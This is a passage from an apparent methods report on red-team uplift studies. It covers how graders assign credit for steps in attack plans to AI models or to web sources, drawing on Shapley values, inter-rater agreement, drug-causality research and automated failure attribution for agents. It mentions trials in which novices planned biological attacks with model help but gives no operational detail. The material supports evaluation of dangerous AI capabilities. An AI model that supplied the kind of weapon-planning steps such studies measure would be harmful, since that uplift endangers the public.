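The tests above work best when only one hypothesis can be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare. Two explanations may work independently, so that evidence for one is not evidence against the other, or they may produce the outcome together. A paste from Model 1 therefore does not rule out a contribution from the web page. Fairfield and Charman recommend making overlapping explanations mutually exclusive where possible. The analyst would compare "Model 1 alone", "the web page alone" and "both", and would have to define "both".

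In step A, either Model 1 or the open web page was enough, so neither was necessary by itself, although the participant may have needed one of the two. Based on provenance, Model 1 gets the credit because the participant did not use the page.

Step B needed both Model 2's search term and the web page, so each is credited with the whole step. An analyst who adds up such credits across a plan will count more contributions than steps, and should not present them as shares of 100%.

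In step C, Model 2 corrected a wrong value. Suppose the wrong value came from a web page. The record should credit Model 2 with the correct value and keep the page as the source of the mistake. An analyst who looks only at the final draft won't see the mistake and will take the correction for an ordinary answer. It is harder to decide how to credit a source that only confirms a value. Such a source deserves credit for the step only if the participant would otherwise have dropped or changed it.

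Credit also depends on how much the participant's question contributed. Someone who asks Model 1, "Is step D correct?" has already supplied the step, and the model's agreement comes too late to pass the hoop test. At the other extreme, a participant pastes in the whole draft and asks what is missing, and the model names the step. Most questions fall somewhere in between. A participant with some training may narrow the problem to two options and ask which is better. A novice with the same model would never get that reply because they would not think to ask. The analyst can credit the question to the participant and the answer to the model. The analyst can also enter the same question in a search engine. If the first result contains the answer, thinking of the question was harder than finding the answer.

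### What a Shapley value hides

It is tempting to settle shared credit with a formula. The best known comes from the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a way in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Let v be 1 if a set of sources is enough for the step to appear and 0 if it is not. With two sources, the first one gets:

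½ × [v(first alone) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(second alone)]

The sources for step A are Model 1 and the web page. The sources for step B are the search term from Model 2 and the web page it led to. We assume that the participant had no other way to reach either step.

| Sources available | Step A (either is enough) | Step B (takes both) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Missing | Missing |
| First alone | Present | Missing |
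| Second alone | Present | Missing |
| Both | Present | Present |
| **Shapley value of each source** | **½** | **½** |

In step A, whichever source comes first provides the step and the other adds nothing. In step B, the first source adds nothing and the second completes the step. Each source therefore adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average contribution is one half for both steps.

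The two steps are very different for a developer. If Model 1 had refused to help with step A, the participant would have used the web page and the plan would be unchanged, but if Model 2 had refused to help with step B, the plan would lack that step. A value of one half doesn't show this difference, so anyone who reports Shapley values should also report what happens when each source is removed.

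Credit for the correction in step C depends on a guess about whether the participant would have asked Model 2 for the value without seeing the web page. If they would have, Model 2 gets a Shapley value of 1 and the page gets 0. If they asked only because the page's figure looked odd, Model 2 alone would not have produced the step, so the formula gives each source one half, even though the page's value was wrong.

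A log records only what happened with both sources available, which is one of the four combinations the calculation needs. With four sources, such as two models, web search and a teammate, there are 16 combinations, and the log still covers only one. A step may also appear in some attempts and not in others, so each combination needs repeated runs with different people. At 20 participants per combination, that is 320 people. The internet-only arm can supply the average result for one of the missing combinations if its members had the same web search and teammates. Nobody can run the combination in which a participant lacks their own prior knowledge. Analysts can fill the gaps with their own estimates, but the Shapley value then summarizes those estimates, and they should label it that way.

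### The finished entries

A usable record keeps the source, the confidence and the judgment about necessity in separate columns. For the invented plan it might look like this:

| Step | Source of the content | Confidence in the source | Would the step be missing or wrong without the models? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model 1 | 0.97 | Probably not | Shared misspelling; a correctly spelled page with the same content was already open |
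| B | Web page, found with a search term from Model 2 | Above 0.99 | Probably (0.88) | Two pasted sentences; several failed searches before the term |
| C | Model 2, correcting a value from a web page | 0.95 | Probably | The notes changed just after the reply; no earlier sign of doubt about the old value |
| D | Cannot tell: prior knowledge or a source outside the log | None given | Probably not | A note from 9:50, half an hour before Model 1's reply |

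The example stipulated from the start that step D came from prior knowledge, but the note from 9:50 rules out only Model 1's reply.

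## How reliably do expert graders assign credit?

A second analyst with the same logs could fill in the last table differently. They might think the participant in step B would have found the page after one more search, or they might credit Model 1 with step D. If experts often differ like this, a finding that models supplied three of ten critical steps depends partly on which expert assigned the credit.

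Experts in a red-team study can score a plan's quality by judging whether it would work, or credit its steps by judging where each one came from. Good agreement among experts on quality scores is not evidence that they would agree well on where the steps came from.

### What a grader needs to know

An expert can score a plan's quality without knowing which arm it came from. The experts who worked with Gupta and colleagues did this, and they were instructed to account for missing or wrong steps in the score but not to identify them. Leaving the steps unidentified saves time and doesn't harm a comparison between arms, but an analyst who later sees a low accuracy score for a phase can't tell which step caused it.

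Removing phrases such as "the LLM told me" may not be enough to keep graders blind, because a plan can still read as if a model wrote it. A team can check by asking graders, after scoring, to guess which arm each plan came from. If there are two arms of equal size and the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked.

A grader who recognises a model's prose still needs a log to credit steps, because style can point to the wrong source. A participant may find a step on a web page and ask a model to tidy the wording, or take an idea from a model and retype it in their own words.

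The grader who credits steps therefore has to read the log, which shows whether an answer came from a chat or a web page. The team can still hide which company made each model, which matters if the grader works for one of those companies or has a favourite. Gupta and colleagues hid the model's identity from participants by calling it FarSite. To hide it from graders, the team also has to remove any text that identifies a model, and someone who uses several models every day may still recognise one. The team can also hide the plan's score, the trial's result and how a colleague labelled the same step, since graders don't need to know them.

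### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two graders read the logs for 100 critical steps and label each step "model" or "other source". They agree on 90 of the steps. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Models dominate | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "model" | 85 | 45 |
| Only grader 1 says "model" | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader 2 says "model" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "other source" | 5 | 45 |
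| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.44** | **0.80** |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders exceed the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first column, each grader says "model" for 90% of steps. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would say "model" for 81% of steps and "other source" for 1%, so they would agree on 82%. They actually agree on 90%, a gain of 8 points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44. In the second column, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 90% agreement is a gain of 40 points out of a possible 50, and kappa is 0.80.

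When one source gets most of the credit, graders are more likely to agree by chance, which lowers kappa. Some researchers regard this as a flaw in the statistic. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), in which two people checked a model's ratings of tutoring chats, uses Gwet's AC1 instead because very uneven labels can make agreement look artificially low. AC1 would be 0.88 and 0.80 for the two columns above, which reverses their order under kappa.

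Still, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because grader 2 agreed on only five of the ten steps that grader 1 credited to another source. Those steps matter to a developer who wants to know what participants achieved without a model. Publishing the full table, or the agreement on each label, avoids choosing one statistic.

A dominant source also makes kappa less precise. With 100 steps, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.77 in the first column and 0.68 to 0.92 in the second. The true uncertainty would be larger because steps from the same plan are not independent.

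Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the two columns it is 0.45 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of graders, with missing labels, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones, so it suits a team of five graders who each read only some of the logs.

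For numerical ratings, such as a grader's confidence that a step came from Model 1, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the steps. If differences between steps account for a variance of 0.06, differences between graders for 0.01 and everything else for 0.03, the correlation is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6. Like kappa, it falls when the steps are similar, even if the graders are just as careful.

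### What red-team studies report

Graders did not assign credit for steps in any of the uplift studies described so far, so those studies report no figure for agreement on that task. Other teams may have measured agreement, including developers who do not publish their methods in full.

Figures on agreement between graders are hard to find, even for scoring quality. Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when two scores were far apart, but they report no kappa, alpha or intraclass correlation. Their results suggest that an expert's background matters. For biological plans made with the model's help, technical experts put the chance of delivering the weapon as intended at 7% on average, while operational experts put it at 25%. That 18-point gap is larger than the study's 10-point threshold for a meaningful difference between arms.

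The gap between panels need not distort the comparison between arms, because each panel scored plans from every arm, and a lenient panel raises all their scores. Step-level attribution lacks this protection, because a grader who tends to credit models whenever the log is unclear raises the models' total.

In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned a biological attack using either Kimi K3 or a pre-launch model called Beam. Two outside specialists helped write the scoring rubric, and one expert used it to grade each final protocol. Specialists can make a rubric more relevant, but with only one grader, we can't tell whether another expert would have given the same scores.

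*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers to state at least the graders' qualifications. For full credit, developers must also report how many graders they used and how they recruited them, partly because scores from a few people may be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues note that STREAM's creators found no model report that met the standard's criteria.

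### Did this drug cause this patient's reaction?

The closest parallel that has been measured is in medicine, where experts judge whether a drug made a patient ill, as with the women who took Lipitor. They consider the timing, other possible causes and whatever tests the hospital ran.

Expert graders agree very little when they have no set procedure. Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, asked five senior experts to estimate the probability that a drug had caused each of 31 reactions. The researchers sorted the estimates into seven levels, from "ruled out" to "certain", and found agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.05). Seven levels make an exact match difficult, so this figure probably exaggerates the disagreement.

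The experts also judged seven criteria. Agreement was good (0.64) on the most concrete one, which covered a reaction where the drug was applied, a toxic level in the blood or a validated test. It was 0.09 on whether the patient had risk factors. Arimone and colleagues recommend giving less weight to criteria on which experts disagree. In a red-team log, a recorded paste is concrete evidence, while the judgment that "the participant could have worked this out" is more like the criterion about risk factors.

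A questionnaire seemed to solve the problem of disagreement between raters in a study by Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. Two physicians and four pharmacists assessed 63 published cases. They first sorted the cases using written definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", and the kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later they assessed the same cases with a scale of ten questions, such as whether the reaction came after the drug and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again. The kappas rose to between 0.69 and 0.86, and the intraclass correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.92. The intraclass correlation was still 0.87 when the raters repeated the exercise four months later.

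Other teams have had less success with the scale. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) had seven raters use it on two sets of 40 hospital cases and found kappas of 0.45 and 0.44. They turned the questions into a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, and reached 0.48 on the first set and 0.60 on the second. But the raters had designed the tool themselves, using the first set of cases.

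Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, then tested the flowchart with four raters who had not helped develop it. For each of 48 cases, two randomly chosen raters used the flowchart and the other two used a World Health Organization system, in which experts choose a category using deliberately loose guidelines. Raters agreed with each other less when they used the flowchart.

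| Study | Raters and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimone and colleagues | 5 raters, 31 cases | Judgment without a set procedure | 0.05 |
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 raters, 63 cases | Definitions of four categories | 0.21 to 0.37 (pairs) |
| Naranjo and colleagues | Same raters and cases | Naranjo scale | 0.69 to 0.86 (pairs) |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 7 raters, two sets of 40 cases | Naranjo scale | 0.45 and 0.44 |
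| Gallagher and colleagues | Same raters and cases | Liverpool flowchart | 0.48 and 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 raters, 48 cases | Loose guidelines | 0.61 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Same raters and cases | Liverpool flowchart | 0.27 |

The kappas in different rows are not strictly comparable, because the cases and the mix of categories differ. Comparisons within a study are more useful, but their results conflict. Mouton and colleagues cite two other studies that compared the Naranjo scale with experts' overall judgment and found similar agreement for both. They suggest that the scale may not transfer well to raters new to it, or to hospital records less complete than published case reports.

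They also identify faults in the flowchart that a red team could easily repeat. Raters often never reached the questions about whether the reaction had returned or had happened before, so they ignored that evidence in about half of the assessments. The flowchart has no instructions for two drugs acting together. All four raters felt that it steered them towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". If a red team's flowchart ended as soon as a grader answered "yes" to "Did the participant paste the step from a model?", the grader would likewise miss the web page that was already open during step A.

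Most of the disagreement came from questions that require judgment. In the study by Naranjo and colleagues, graders disagreed mainly about whether something else could have caused the reaction, and pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "I do not know". Mouton and colleagues found a similar split over whether an underlying disease had caused the reaction. For a red team's plan, the equivalent question is whether another source could have supplied the step. A biologist and a specialist in computer logs may well answer it differently, so a team needs both kinds of grader and should check whether the two groups disagree systematically.

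### Would the patient have survived?

Reviewers who decide whether better care would have prevented a death face a question much like whether a contribution was necessary, since they have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians made such judgments from hospital records. The kappas for a single review ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 for deaths, and from 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events in general.

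Averaging several reviews helps, but it takes many of them. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of one death before relying on the result for a serious decision, such as imposing sanctions. The usual formula for the reliability of an average gives similar numbers. If one review has a reliability r, the average of k reviews has:

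reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual graders is r = 0.35, averaging eight reviews gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging 17 gives 0.90. For a plan with ten critical steps, eight graders would have to make 80 judgments. Few red teams could get eight reviews for more than a handful of steps. Averaging also reduces only the errors that differ from grader to grader. If all eight underestimate what a novice can find with a search engine, their average will contain the same error.

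Experts often disagree about whether a harm was avoidable, even when they accept that a drug caused it. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged 50 reactions, with an overall kappa of 0.31. Three pairs of reviewers each agreed on 60% of cases, yet their kappas were only 0.23, 0.20 and 0.12, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real data.

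### What changes when graders know the outcome

Graders can also make the same error because they know the outcome. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known result as more predictable than it was.

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether the severity of a patient's injury changed how 112 anesthesiologists judged the care. The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury, then wrote a second version of each that was identical except for the severity of the injury. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points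 when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on red-team logs, where the effect could be smaller or larger. A grader who knows that the plan succeeded may give a model too much credit by treating its passing suggestion as the breakthrough. The grader may also give the model too little credit, because the search term for step B can seem obvious once they know it worked, leading them to conclude that the participant would have thought of it anyway.

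Tracing only successful plans makes this worse, because every grader then knows the outcome. It also introduces selection bias. Suppose 20 of 100 plans succeed, and a model's suggestion appears in 16 of those 20 and in 64 of the 80 that fail. The success rate is 20% both with the suggestion (16 of 80) and without it (4 of 20), but the suggestion looks important to a grader who traces only the successful plans.

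A team should therefore also trace a random sample of failed plans and mix them with the successful ones. Hiding the score won't fully hide the outcome, since an expert can often tell from the plan whether it would work. To judge whether the model was necessary for a step, the team can give the grader only the log up to the moment before the step appeared. The grader then estimates how likely the participant was to reach the step without the model. This is harder than explaining the step afterward, but it prevents the plan's outcome from influencing the grader.

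### Written rules, second graders and adjudication

The drug studies give only qualified support for written rules, which seem to help when graders have practised with them and when they fit the cases. Rules for red-team logs should at least cover steps with two sources, sources that merely confirm a value, and gaps in the log. The team should also count "cannot tell" as a label when calculating agreement, because dropping the steps with that label would leave only the easier ones and make the graders look more consistent than they are.

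Practice may matter as much as the wording. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, three experts first tried the World Health Organization system on five cases and missed their target kappa of 0.50. They discussed where they had read the criteria differently, then reached 0.641 on five new cases and 0.762 on the 337 judgments in the main study. The later cases may have been easier, so the discussion may not explain all of the improvement. But a pilot like this takes little work, and a team that misses its target can fix the rules before it grades any real plans.

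A team can measure agreement only through independent double coding, in which two people label the same steps without consulting each other. The team has to calculate agreement from the labels the two coders gave before any discussion. It also needs a fair number of steps. Even with 48 cases, the kappa of 0.61 that Mouton and colleagues found had a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.80.

When two graders disagree, an adjudicator can settle the label. This gives the team one answer for each step but doesn't make the original judgments more reliable. The published record should keep both graders' labels, because their disagreement marks the steps where the evidence is weak. The adjudicator should read the log before seeing the labels. Otherwise they are likely to pick the more persuasive one when both may be wrong.

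An adjudicator also never sees the steps on which both graders made the same mistake. Suppose each of two graders labels 90 of 100 steps correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one step and disagree on about 18. If they share habits, such as searching the chats before the browser history, they might both be wrong on eight steps and disagree on only four. Their agreement would rise from 82% to 96%, although neither grader would be more accurate.

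Gallagher and colleagues saw something like this while developing their flowchart. Using an early version, the seven raters called 85% of reactions "definite" and reached a kappa of 0.51. The team rejected that version because raters could reach "definite" without strong evidence, although the next version produced lower kappas of 0.27 and 0.13 on two sets of ten cases. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that raters "could also all be wrong". They point out that no definite standard exists for deciding which reactions a drug really caused, so they had to compare their raters with a panel of three experts, who could also have been wrong.

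### Test logs with known sources

Red-team researchers can improve on this by making logs for which they know the source of each step. A staff member plays the participant and follows a script, taking step A from a model, step B from a web page and step C from a pre-session briefing. The graders receive the log without the script, and the team counts how often the graders name the right source.

The script should include cases likely to fool graders. The staff member can retype a model's answer in different words, open a page and ignore it, or ask a model to confirm a step they already know. Some steps should come from a printed sheet that leaves no trace in the log, so that "cannot tell" is the best answer. The team should mix these logs with real ones so that graders don't take extra care over the test. Putting different harmless misspellings in each source can help the team confirm that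 the staff member followed the script, but the team should remove the misspellings before graders see the log.

The results show which sources graders confuse and whether their confidence is justified. If graders say they are 97% sure of each of 100 labels and only 80 are right, the team should not rely on a stated confidence of 97% in the real plans. The test needs to be reasonably large, because a grader who gets 45 of 50 steps right (90%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 96%.

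Known error rates also let a team correct its totals, which matters most when one source dominates. Suppose 95 of 100 steps came from models and five from elsewhere, and graders label 90% of each kind correctly. They will credit about 4.5 of the five steps to another source, but will also do so for about 9.5 of the 95 that came from models. The total is 14, nearly three times the true number, and most of those 14 labels are wrong. The team can recover the true share by subtracting the 10% rate of false labels and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

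(14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%

The correction works only for the total, because it doesn't show which of the 14 labels are wrong. It also assumes that graders make errors at the same rate on real logs as on test logs. Real participants work less neatly than staff following a script, and may half remember something they read two weeks earlier, so graders will probably make more errors on real logs.

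A script also shows only where a step came from, not whether the participant needed that source. To test how well graders judge need, a team could use the replay in which 30 of 100 new participants reached step B without Model 2. Graders who had seen only the log up to 10:57 could estimate that share before learning the result, and the team could compare their estimates with the 30%.

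## Can software assign the credit instead?

Few red teams could pay for eight expert reviews of every critical step, so they may want a language model to read the logs instead. The closest task that researchers have tested at length is automated failure attribution, which concerns AI agents. These are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, searching the web, opening files or running code. Several agents often share a task, with one planning while others browse or write code. When they fail, another language model reads the log and has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, where the task went wrong. Like a red team's log, this log mixes contributions from several sources and ends in a single result, but the result is a failure and people did none of the work.

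### Finding the step where a task failed

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the task with a benchmark called Who&When. It has 184 logs of failed attempts at questions that required web browsing or reading files. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system of five hand-designed agents, and have up to 130 steps.

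Under the benchmark's definition, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Nobody reran the agents to check, so the labels rest on the judgment of three experts. They divided the logs among themselves, named an agent and a step for each, and marked the labels they doubted, which made up 15% to 30% of the total depending on the expert. They disagreed about some of the doubtful cases at first, but discussed them until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The benchmark includes only the labels they agreed on, not their earlier disagreements.

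Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o search each log for the mistake in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be the mistake. In the third, a binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

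Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, all three methods found the step less often than a random guess would, unless GPT-4o also saw the correct answer to the original question.

Near misses are weak evidence that software could give a human grader a useful shortlist. Reading each long log all at once got within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time. A random guess finds the exact step about 4% of the time, so a window of 11 steps could contain it up to 46% of the time by chance.

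The models did better on totals. Across the long logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A red team could likewise get a roughly correct total from unreliable labels. It could also get one from a model that always credits the busiest source, but that model's labels would be no help in working out who supplied a particular step.

### Newer models and fuller logs

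Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o work out which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace the final mistake backwards. Their method looks for errors that passed from step to step and for loops in which agents kept repeating something that did not work. It selects up to four candidates, and GPT-4o judges which one, if corrected, would have saved the task.

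Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do about as well with a simple prompt. The table compares these results with the original results for GPT-4o without access to the correct answer.

| Method and model | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
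| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |
| Error-propagation modelling, GPT-4o | 67% | 74% | 50% | 33% |
| Simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 79% | 46% | 39% |

Judging by the percentages, the last two rows seem to cover about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so 36% and 39% differ by a single log. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels. Even so, the best of them miss the decisive step in about half of the short logs and more than 60% of the long ones.

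Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. On the short logs, the classifier for one Qwen model found the step that caused the failure 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the model's best written answers. They conclude that models' activations contain information about the failure that is missing from their written answers. But the classifiers were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned where in a log the labelled step tends to be.

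Errors are harder to find in longer logs. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps with all three methods. Liao and colleagues report that their method holds up better, but they have only 9 to 11 logs in each length group. The position of the error also matters. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model located 8% of the errors in the first third of Magentic-One's logs and 52% of those in the last third. They suggest that an early planning mistake often causes no visible trouble until much later. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 long runs, the median number of steps after the root error is 48.

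A red team's log can be far longer. At the average rates in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a participant with access to models would have entered about 850 prompts, not counting searches and web pages. Models usually miss early errors, and they may also miss an early suggestion that shaped a decision weeks later.

Fuller logs help software identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read, and Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its cases, developers cannot reliably find the cause. Their new benchmark of 220 failures also records each agent's instructions, the messages and tool results it received, and the design of the system. With these additions, accuracy rose from 17% to 30% at naming the step and from 54% to 66% at naming the agent. For a red team, the nearest equivalent is saving the full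 answers and web pages that a participant saw.

People also agreed less on the step than on the agent. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before their three annotators discussed the cases, though they do not say how many logs this covers. Their rules also differ from Who&When's. Suppose Model 1 gives a participant a wrong value, and Model 2, asked to check it, approves it. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive error is Model 1's because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame Model 2 because the mistake was recoverable until the check failed. A red team has to choose such a rule before it can call a model's answer right or wrong.

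### What rerunning an agent establishes

Researchers can test a diagnosis by restoring an agent to an earlier state and running it again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this to score diagnoses without human labels. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step, insert the new action and let the agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help:

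effect of the repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent handled refunds for late deliveries but got the final email to the customer wrong. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five when it repeated its original action. Two had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three in five. Correcting either step could therefore rescue the run. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with its original action.

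Across 62 failures, the best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51 points, though no difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis ranked the models by the effect of their repairs, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. It would have come first if they had ranked the models by how often each chose the same step as the others. Agreement among models is therefore a weak guide to whether their diagnoses lead to successful repairs.

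Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished log cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it. A rerun can reveal the difference because only one thing changes, but it does not prove that the repaired step was the original cause, since a later action may compensate for an earlier mistake.

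Some methods that sound like replay don't rerun the task to its end. In the "counterfactual verification" by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o gives its opinion about what would have happened. Chen and colleagues do rerun the agents, but check only the next three steps, not the final result. Their method raised accuracy at finding the responsible step from 30% to 33%.

Replay can also show that there is no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures by customer-service agents and found only 66 in which an action made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. By convention, the label for such a failure goes near the end of the log, so a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did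 little better than chance.

All this depends on restoring the agent's situation exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 70 of 94 coding runs; the others printed output that changed each time, such as random tokens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that their saved states looked identical but left out the agent's position in a sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%. Copies restored from the same state all agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed this. Saving the position as well fixed the problem.

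### From one failure to every step of a success

A tool for failure attribution can stop when it finds one repair that works, because a single mistake can make a task fail. A plan works only if every critical step is right, so a tool for crediting a successful plan has to label every step. If it labelled each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would label all ten correctly only 35% of the time.

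The software also has to search for something different. In a red-team study, an expert has already listed the critical steps, and the software has to find each step's source among hundreds of messages and pages, then decide whether the participant could have got the step elsewhere. Accuracy on Who&When does not show how well a model would do this. Ordinary text matching may be enough to trace a passage that the participant pasted, but paraphrases, corrections and half-remembered ideas are harder to trace.

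*VERSE* (2026), a method for improving coding agents, applies replay to successful runs. It removes steps from a run and keeps the shorter version if it still solves the task. The remaining steps are enough to solve the task, but which steps remain may depend on what the method removes first. In step A of the invented plan, either Model 1's answer or the open web page would be enough. If the software removed Model 1 first, it would keep the page and mark the model as unnecessary, and removing the page first would give the opposite result.

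Having a software agent take over the participant's draft could badly overstate what a novice would have found alone. An agent would avoid the problem that people cannot forget what they have learned, but it runs on a language model that may already know what the participant had to ask Model 2. Blocking the chat window would not remove that knowledge. The rerun would show what this agent could do from draft 6, which may be useful to know about agents.

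Human logs also lack much of what fuller agent logs contain. When Chen and colleagues removed only the record of what each agent read, accuracy at finding the step fell from 30% to 19%. A participant's log never contains that record in full, because it leaves out what the person remembered or worked out alone.

### Would a model favour fluent or model-written text?

If a participant types a rough but correct idea into a chat and the chat model returns it in polished sentences, a language model reading the log might credit the polished version rather than the original. Experiments on agents' logs offer some indirect evidence of this risk.

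In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied logs from a text game in which other researchers had inserted one error into each run. In 310 of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the later steps, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most nine. This suggests that the trained models had relied on where the reasoning stopped.

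They also had a model reword the reasoning at the faulty step. This barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the exact wording seems to matter little for these two models. But the original reasoning also came from a model, so the experiment does not show what would happen if one passage came from a person and the other from a model.

The label on a passage may matter more than its style. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) in which researchers presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as something from a user, a tool or its memory. Changing the label raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Although those models were solving problems rather than assigning credit, the result is a reason to replace names such as "user" and "assistant" with neutral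 labels before a model codes a log. It also makes sense to use a coding model from a company whose models the participants did not use.

A red team can test for favouritism with scripted logs. It would make two versions of each log that differ only in whether the participant's idea is written in rough or polished prose. If the coder gives the participant less credit in the rough version, it is responding to style.

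### Checking a language model as a coder

A language model can code a log in minutes and does not get tired, but it may not give the same answer twice. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures again, and it chose the same step 74% of the time with the original prompt and 71% with a reworded one. If each log had only one right answer, at least one of the two labels would be wrong whenever they differed, so the model's average accuracy over the two runs with the original prompt could be at most 87%. It could be much lower, because a model can repeat its mistakes.

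Two models can also apply the same category differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders decide which of 41 papers changed an agent's history or state partway through a run. One counted 22 papers, and the other, which applied the category more strictly, counted 13. In a separate check, a model agreed with existing labels in all 50 cases, but it could see those labels, so its judgments were not independent.

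Validation on human conversations, such as the tutoring chats in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, is a closer guide than accuracy on agents' logs. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also used models as annotators in their study of novices. Even good results on such material would not show that software can make the harder judgment of whether a participant needed a source, so a red team should compare the software's labels with human labels on its own logs and report agreement for each label.

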